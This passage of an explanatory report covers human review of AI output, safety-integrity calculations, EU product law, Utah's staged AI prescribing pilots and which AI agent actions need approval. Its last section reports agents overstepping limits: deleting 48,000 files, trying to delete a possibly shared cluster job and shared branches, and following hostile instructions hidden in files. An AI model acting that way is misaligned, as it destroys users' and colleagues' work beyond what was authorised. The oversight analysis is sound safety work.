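Explanations of an AI's output do not always help reviewers catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that showing the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors identify and correct errors. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation probably helps if the reviewer can check it against source material such as a scan or CV, but it can mislead if it only makes the answer sound more convincing.

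Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its output doesn't shape their first impression. Any disagreement then shows them where to look again. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first seems to make reviewers more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. It also saves no time, so it may suit only a random sample of applications, like the one suggested earlier for US agencies.

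A deployer can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting test cases. Airports already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. An employer could take 100 old applications, give them scores it knows to be wrong, and mix them into recruiters' normal work over several months. If recruiters corrected 60 of the scores, the true rate at which they catch such errors would probably be between 50% and 69%. The employer would have to keep the test cases from affecting real decisions, and should include scores that are wrong in the ways the tool is known to fail. The test also gives reviewers feedback they often lack, but it is less certain that it makes them more alert in hiring or benefits work.

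Reviewers need the authority to override or stop the system, but the experiments suggest that authority isn't enough. The participants in Wilson's study, the caseworkers in Los Angeles and the doctors in Pakistan could all reject any output without asking anyone, and many still accepted wrong ones. Authority probably matters more at work, where a refusal has consequences for the reviewer. It is useful only if the reviewer also has time, information and some protection from blame. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, which presents a report on public benefits, recommends adequate resources, transparent interfaces and structured feedback for the same reason.

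The evidence for training aimed at people's own biases is weaker. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose candidates. They tended to choose against the stereotypes about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing, because heavy workloads, missing information and badly timed approval steps can weaken it. Green proposed something similar, and requiring such tests would improve Article 14. Deployers that rely on reviewers to make a system acceptable should have to measure which errors those reviewers catch.

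In the invented test described earlier, the CV-scoring tool missed 70 of 200 suitable women. Recruiters who read every application and caught errors at the rates in the mammogram study would recover between 14 and 32 of those women, but they would recover none if they read only the applications the tool recommended. After the provider stopped the tool from penalising career breaks, it missed 48 women in a new test of the same size. That is 22 fewer, which is within the range that careful reviewers might achieve, and the improvement doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

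## How strong must a safeguard be when a failure can injure someone?

When a failure can injure someone, engineers start from the accident rate they will tolerate and work out how reliable the safeguard must be. It usually has to be far more reliable than a human reviewer. The lowest grade in the main engineering standard requires a safeguard to work in more than nine out of ten cases, but the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

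The method comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems. Its main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats the standard's order of preference, in which designers should first make the equipment itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For example, if a factory could use warm water instead of high-pressure steam, its designers should consider that change before buying a better shutdown system.

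### From an accident rate to a failure probability

Suppose a food factory has a gas-fired steam boiler, and an AI system adjusts the burner to save fuel. The hazard is that the pressure rises until the boiler bursts. As a safeguard, a pressure switch closes the gas valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit.

The engineers first estimate how often the factory will need this shutdown. From the records of similar boilers and tests of the AI controller, they expect the pressure to pass the limit about once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. They then choose a tolerable rate for a burst, here 1 in 10,000 a year. A burst requires both a demand and a failed shutdown, so:

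Demands per year × probability of failure per demand = accidents per year

0.2 × p = 0.0001

p = 0.0005

The shutdown may therefore fail in one of every 2,000 demands, counting the switch, the wiring and the valve together. IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, describes SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands. The bands below apply to safeguards needed no more than once a year.

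| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free trials needed to show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

The boiler's shutdown needs SIL 3. This level also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the safeguard, because the failure rate of its parts doesn't account for design mistakes.

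The AI affects the burst rate even though it is not part of the shutdown. If a software update makes the pressure pass the limit once a year instead of once every five years, the same shutdown allows 0.0005 bursts a year, five times the tolerable rate.

A second safeguard can make the target easier to meet. If the boiler also has a mechanical relief valve that fails in 1 of 100 demands, the shutdown can be allowed to fail in 1 of 20, which is only SIL 1. This works only if the two fail independently. If limescale blocks both of them in 1 of 1,000 demands, the burst rate rises to about 0.0003 a year, three times the tolerable rate, although each device still looks good enough by itself.

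The tolerable rate is a matter of judgement. ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as what people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. One burst in 10,000 years may sound remote to people at the factory, but a supplier with 500 such boilers in use should expect one every 20 years.

Many safeguards must act more than once a year. For example, a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near may have to do so fifty times a day. For such safeguards, IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 requires fewer than one in 10 million hours.

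### The cost of proof

Supporting the boiler's figure of 0.0005 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 failure-free trials. If the true failure probability were 0.0005, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 5,990. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to roughly 9,500.

At 0.2 demands a year, it would take 30,000 years to observe 6,000 real demands, so engineers create demands artificially. For ordinary equipment, they can also test the installed device regularly and use failure records from thousands of similar switches and valves, but a newly trained AI model has no such records.

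The robot's camera requires even more evidence. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, a company would need about 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand identical robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours, and a new version of the model could make much of that evidence obsolete.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Six thousand frames of one worker crossing a factory floor are closer to one trial than to 6,000. Simulation can easily supply many different cases, but its results are only as reliable as its imitation of dust, glare and people who behave oddly.

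### Why learned systems strain the method

A pressure switch has a complete specification, such as "close the valve above 10 bar". A camera that must recognise people doesn't, because nobody can list every way a person may look while crouching behind a pallet or carrying a sheet of metal. As ISO/IEC explains, developers of learned systems rely less on a specification and more on data. Testers can check the examples they thought of, but they can't easily tell how much of real life those examples cover.

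Conditions can also change, for example when a factory installs new lighting or switches to a different fuel, and the model then receives data unlike its training data. Retraining does not always help. ISO/IEC warns that adding everyday examples can make a model fit rare but real conditions less well, and these are often the conditions in which a safeguard has to work. A model that keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

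Duplicating an AI model helps less than duplicating ordinary hardware. If a sensor fails at random 1 in 100 times it is needed, two independent sensors will both fail 1 in 10,000 times. A second copy of an AI model gives no such protection against a flaw in the model. If the flaw makes one copy miss a worker in dark overalls, the other will miss the same worker. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Even two different models can miss the same things if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

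ISO/IEC found in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards still did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. Its report classifies AI by how a company uses it and how well existing methods can check it. The uses run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it. The technology is class I if existing methods are sufficient to check it, class II if they are only partly sufficient, and class III if they don't work.

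A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft in October 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification's first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI. The IEC is also revising IEC 61508. A draft of the revision on the website of BSI, the British standards body, applies to class I technology, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It has no such provision for class III, so a company with a class III model would have little official support for using it to perform a safety function.

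### A simple limit around the AI

Engineers usually keep the AI out of the safety function. In the boiler house, the AI can adjust the burner only within a fixed range, and the pressure switch cuts off the gas if the pressure still gets too high. The fixed range is a limiter, which blocks commands that are too extreme. The switch and valve are a shutdown, which puts the equipment into a safe state. The engineers then have to prove that a switch and a valve work, which is much easier than proving that a neural network does.

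When a failure can injure someone, the safeguard needs to be independent of the AI system. Ideally, it has its own sensor, logic and power supply, and neither the AI nor a routine software update can change its limit or turn it off.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this idea to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can ignite once it makes up 4% of the air. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The AI system estimates the size of a leak from early readings and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can use the forecast to act early and avoid a costly emergency shutdown. If the gas still reaches the flammable limit, a conventional controller closes the valves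 regardless of the AI's forecast.

The forecast's average error in concentration was almost twice the precision of the sensors. The data also came from an experimental channel, not a ship, so the forecast could be less accurate on board. The advantage of the design is that the shutdown still works if the forecast is wrong. However, the AI and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown. Separate sensors for the shutdown would reduce that risk.

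ISO/IEC lists similar patterns, including a non-AI backup that takes over when something goes wrong, a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, and a system that compares the outputs of several models. Comparing outputs is the weakest pattern if the models make the same mistakes.

An independent shutdown works best when the danger is easy to measure and stopping is safe. A light curtain stops a robot when something breaks a beam. It is simple to test, but it halts production for a stray box as well as for a person. A company that wants people and robots to share a workspace therefore has good reason to put AI inside the safety function, but it must then meet the full burden of proof.

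Stopping can also be dangerous. If an AI system controls the pumps that keep a town from flooding, the safe response to a failure is to hand control to a conventional program or a person. A limiter can also fail to prevent harm that builds up while the system stays within its limits. For example, an AI system might keep the pressure in a water main within bounds but change it so often that the pipe eventually cracks.

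### Guidance for power, water and other infrastructure

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed joint government advice on this subject, and following it is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water-treatment plant.

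CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would be enough. Predictive models are already common close to the equipment, where they can, for example, identify a generator that will soon need repair. Large language models usually run in the business network and may use data exported from the plant. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but their lower error rate does not yet prove that they fail as rarely as once in 2,000 times.

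The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. This is sensible for slow decisions, such as when to service a pump. It can't be the main protection when decisions are fast, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, as CISA acknowledges. Even an operator who caught 90% of dangerous commands in time would fall just short of SIL 1.

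Operators should therefore set safe operating bounds, watch for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and decide in advance when to return to a non-AI system. They should test the AI away from the live plant first, then on realistic equipment. Staff need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand and to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. CISA also prefers that plants send data out to an AI system rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant, which an attacker could use.

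False alarms can be a serious problem even when the error rate is low. A leak detector that makes one judgement a minute and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 judgements will produce about 53 false alarms a year. If a real leak occurs once every five years, operators will see about 260 false alarms for each real one, and they may well start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off. For this reason, CISA tells operators to compare false positives with the rate of real events.

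The guidance leaves each operator to set its own thresholds, understandably, since a dam and a traffic light need different ones. But a plant can follow the advice in general terms and still have a weak shutdown. A calculation like the one for the boiler would show whether the thresholds are strict enough.

### When EU product law makes AI high-risk

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a SIL either. Product-safety laws and technical standards deal with how reliable a safeguard must be. Under the Act's product route, in Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment before sale. Those laws cover lifts, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices, among others.

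A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of both.

| AI function | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a robot when a person enters its work area | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Saving gas in a household appliance | Yes, if a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide | Its failure could endanger people |
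| Timing the doors of a lift | Yes, if a fault could injure someone | Its failure could endanger people |
| Learning a household's routine to set the thermostat | Usually not | A fault normally means discomfort or a higher bill |
| Recommending music in a toy | No | A fault is harmless |

The Commission wrote the draft before the July 2026 amendments, but these examples probably still hold. The European Parliament and Council kept both tests when they excluded components that only add convenience or efficiency.

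The result of the failure test depends on the design of the whole product. If a gas appliance has an independent cut-off that reliably prevents carbon monoxide from building up, the manufacturer could argue that a fault in the AI no longer endangers anyone. An authority might object that the cut-off can fail too, but the argument is still reasonable because the Commission excludes merely theoretical dangers, and accepting it would reward manufacturers for using the kind of safeguard engineers prefer.

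Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows official standards. According to the European Commission, the AI in such a product is still high-risk, because the law subjects the product to closer scrutiny either way. Under the amended Act, the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only if it also follows official standards or specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data and accuracy. The only standard cited so far is on quality management and does not cover them all. If some requirements are still not covered when the duties begin, these manufacturers will need an outside body.

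The amendments also exclude products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

Infrastructure mostly falls under Annex III, which lists safety components used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider of such a component checks its own compliance. A lift controller may therefore need an outside assessment while an AI system that protects a city's water supply does not, even though a failure of the water system could harm far more people.

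### What changed for machinery and other products

In the biggest change of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

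Supporters of the change can point out that a robot manufacturer now has one main set of rules to follow, enforced by authorities that understand machines. But the new requirements don't exist yet, so nobody can check whether they offer the same protection. The list also omits the AI Act's duties for deployers. The AI Act would not require a factory that buys a robot with an AI safety camera to assign trained people to oversee it, and workers would have to rely on workplace-safety law for that.

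Other products in the main part of the list, such as lifts and toys, stay under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and it may then limit the overlapping duties. The European Parliament and Council require that this not lower the overall level of protection. For a safety function, the comparison should include how often each set of rules would allow the safeguard to fail, because two laws can both require a "reliable" shutdown but allow very different failure rates.

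## How can a high-risk task be handed to AI in stages?

Testing a prescribing system on old medical records doesn't show how real patients will answer its questions. Regulators therefore sometimes let an AI system start a task under full human review, then work more independently as evidence of safe performance accumulates. Under this approach, called staged authority, a plan limits what the system may do, sets the results it must achieve before each step, and specifies what will return it to full review. Without a rule for going back, a system that performed well one month could keep working with less review even if it performed badly the next.

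### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

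Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for a limited time if the agency that enforces it agrees. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the service in the company's proposal. The contract makes the attached safety protocol binding and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

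The limits on scope probably protect patients as much as the reviews do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only mild skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the system can choose only between preapproved treatments, using facial images and structured clinical data. A wrong choice is therefore more likely to cause sore skin than lasting injury. But some of these limits depend on patients answering questions correctly, since a facial photograph doesn't show whether someone is pregnant.

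Published accounts differ on how many physicians review the AI's decisions and how often, which affects how many errors the reviews are likely to catch. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews, then a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. Before a pilot can apply to move to the next stage, the office also requires the AI and the physicians to agree in at least 95% of cases, across "hundreds of cases", with no missed "hard stop" (a patient the system should have blocked).

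The rule for returning to an earlier stage is stricter than the rule for advancing to the next one. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach to the state within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy immediately, and physicians review every prescription again. The office can also end a pilot at any time, for any reason.

### What error-free cases can prove

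The boiler calculation also works in reverse. After n cases without a serious error, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Where Utah uses this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | First stage of two pilots for renewals |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's second stage |
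| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of the second stage in the same two pilots, as first agreed |

If Nolla later treated 20,000 people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 120 serious errors. One serious error among the 500 cases would raise the limit to about 0.9%. Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the harm, since most people would accept a higher risk of being given an unsuitable face cream than of having a dangerous bleed.

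The calculation assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. The experiments on doctors checking AI advice suggest they may catch only half, in which case a true serious-error rate of about 6% is still plausible after 100 cases with no errors found. The calculation also assumes that later patients will resemble the first 100. If the first 100 are mostly young adults with simple acne, their results reveal little about how well the AI would assess a 50-year-old with rosacea, which can look similar.

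An agreement rate doesn't measure how often the AI makes serious errors. A 95% threshold would let Nolla's system advance after five disagreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 11%. Some disagreements will be harmless, such as a preference for one suitable cream over another, and the AI and the physician can also agree on the wrong treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That would pass the threshold, but it doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

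Utah set a higher threshold for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Even so, a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck. A lucky pass is much less likely in the larger second stage, but by then the prescriptions have already gone out.

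Once physicians check only a sample, they are unlikely to find rare errors quickly. If a system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two contain serious errors, a random 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can detect a general decline in quality, but individual patients then depend mostly on hard stops, pharmacists and their own ability to notice that something is wrong.

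### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot covers a narrower task with more dangerous drugs. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, but includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes injectables, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and painkillers, though the list shows that the painkiller exclusion cannot be complete.

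Under the agreement, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal they doubt to a physician.

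The original plan required physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reached a pharmacy, and to review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The plan was weak because it counted all the drugs together. If only five of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners, and all five were correct, the error rate for those drugs could still plausibly be as high as 45%.

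The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Staged authority is supposed to produce changes like these, although outside doctors had to point out some of the risks first.

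Early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate." An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. TechTarget later reported that physicians agreed with the system's recommendation in most cases over five months.

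A physician still approved every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents does not show what would happen without physicians. The agreement rate is more informative, although automation bias may inflate it.

### From a safety driver to an empty car

California stages automated driving in a similar way. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Each permit covers specified conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

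The department's proposed 2025 revision of these rules would require at least 50,000 test miles for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks, before a company can move to the next stage. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, a rate of one crash every 17,000 miles would still be plausible. Measuring rare harms takes far more evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US. The minimum is therefore better for finding common faults than for proving that a car is safe.

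A regulator can withdraw authority in steps, as happened with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire chief, who said that robotaxis had obstructed emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. In October a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

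The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment that month but left its permit to test with a safety driver in place. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. According to the department, Cruise did not at first show it the footage of the dragging. A rule for returning to an earlier stage is much weaker if the regulator depends on the company to reveal the event that should trigger the return.

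A recall can correct a fault without withdrawing a permit. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo corrected the fault with an update while the cars stayed in service. Austin's school district had reported further violations after an earlier fix, so it had reason to want the cars off the road at school times until Waymo showed that the update worked.

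Driving also shows why reviewing an AI's work afterward suits only some tasks. If a physician finds the next day that an acne cream was unsuitable, the patient can usually stop using it before it does much harm, but reviewing a car's driving the next day cannot help someone it has already hit. California's move from a safety driver to an empty car is therefore a bigger step than Nolla's move from approval to daily review.

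### Changing a medical AI after approval

A new version of a medical AI can make earlier safety evidence obsolete, but banning all updates would leave known faults unfixed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this problem through predetermined change control plans. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. If the FDA has already approved a plan that specifies the changes, the manufacturer can make them without another application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans.

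The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks a manufacturer to describe each planned change, the method for making and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. The method must cover the data, the retraining, the pass marks and how users will receive the update. For example, the maker of software that highlights fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it with images from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 285 of 300 fractures in fresh images, with no more false alarms than before. If a version finds only 280, the company cannot release it under the plan.

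These plans let a product improve within its approved use but generally don't let it take over a clinician's role. The manufacturer would probably need a new review before the fracture software could issue diagnoses without a radiologist. Staged authority and a change plan therefore address different risks, and an AI prescriber that learns from its cases needs both.

It is unclear how federal rules apply to Utah's pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson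 said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Utah's AI office says its agreements leave the FDA's powers intact, which is true but does not settle whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA review.

### Objections from doctors and the case for access

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and recommended immediate suspension. State officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did not address the board's concern about later renewals without a physician's prior approval.

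The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer, and renewing the drug could then cause dangerous bleeding. The American College of Physicians says a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. It also argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic had a study of 500 telehealth consultations, but the company's own scientists wrote it, and it compared diagnoses and treatment plans, not renewal decisions.

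Supporters compare the AI with the care people actually get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and notes that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctors who cover for a colleague often renew prescriptions without a detailed review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking a doctor. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to 125,000 deaths a year in the US. But people also skip medicines for other reasons, such as side effects and cost, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

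The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in its comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas Doctronic's system relies on a conversation and a record of past prescriptions. It may lack recent blood test results or a record that a hospital stopped a drug. The office considered requiring access to full health records but decided this would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that the company record why any patient declines.

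The office proposed stricter conditions for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also supports Smith's objection that the original list was too broad.

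Learning from real use is a good argument for the first stage, because a physician still protects patients while the state collects evidence, but it is a weaker argument for the later stages, where patients take on more risk and most of the gain in access should appear. To justify that risk, Utah would need to show that people who use the service miss fewer doses or have fewer complications than similar people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. As the memorandum acknowledges, the pilot's users choose to take part, so a simple comparison with other patients could mislead.

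The objections have already changed the process. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. These checks will matter more as the tasks expand. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) lists three pilots approved in October that could eventually provide care without human review, and Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's founders hope to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. A clean record on renewals would be weak evidence for that step, because the system would have to decide whether a patient needs an antibiotic at all, so new prescriptions should start again under full review.

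## Which actions of an AI agent need approval or a block?

An AI agent's action needs a person's approval or an automatic block if it can't be undone, affects more than the user's own work, sends data somewhere new, or wasn't requested by the user. Most actions meet none of these conditions and can run unchecked.

Developers sort a software agent's individual actions before they run because the agent chooses its own steps as it works. In one afternoon it may read a thousand files, install a program and delete a database, and a clean record of reading files is no evidence that it deletes the right things. Utah's acne prescriber, by contrast, does the same task for every patient, so its first hundred prescriptions are some evidence about the next one. Actions are also sorted beforehand because an agent can work too fast for anyone watching to stop it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*,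 reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What makes an action risky

The most important criterion is whether the action can be undone. If an agent spoils a document in a folder that keeps earlier versions, the user can restore it in a minute, but the user can't take back an email the agent has sent to a customer.

An action is also riskier if it affects more than the user's own files. In an example from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's.

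When an agent sends data, the destination matters as much as the content. Uploading a company's code to the team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public website could expose trade secrets.

Authorisation is the hardest of the four to judge because people give vague instructions. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused lines of development in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. To clear a blocked action, Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action.

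Agents can overstep because they take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of their own. Anthropic designed its checks mainly for the first two causes, which it had seen in its own testing, but a block on a dangerous deletion works regardless of why the agent attempted it.

Software developers already use similar criteria. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Whether participants allowed an action depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions and access to sensitive data. But they could not always apply these criteria, because they understood an agent mainly through its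 visible results and were less sure what it did in the background.

### How common are irreversible actions?

Actions that need approval or a block seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

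The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 calls. Agents with no visible safeguard made 25 times that many calls, so the averages do not show whether safeguards covered the irreversible ones.

The figures are also rough. Claude itself classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the researchers treat the figure for human involvement as an upper bound. But some customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic could not see, and some calls probably came from tests with no real consequences.

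The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, so the irreversible share could be higher for agents that make payments or write to patients. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where approving every step takes longer.

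### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

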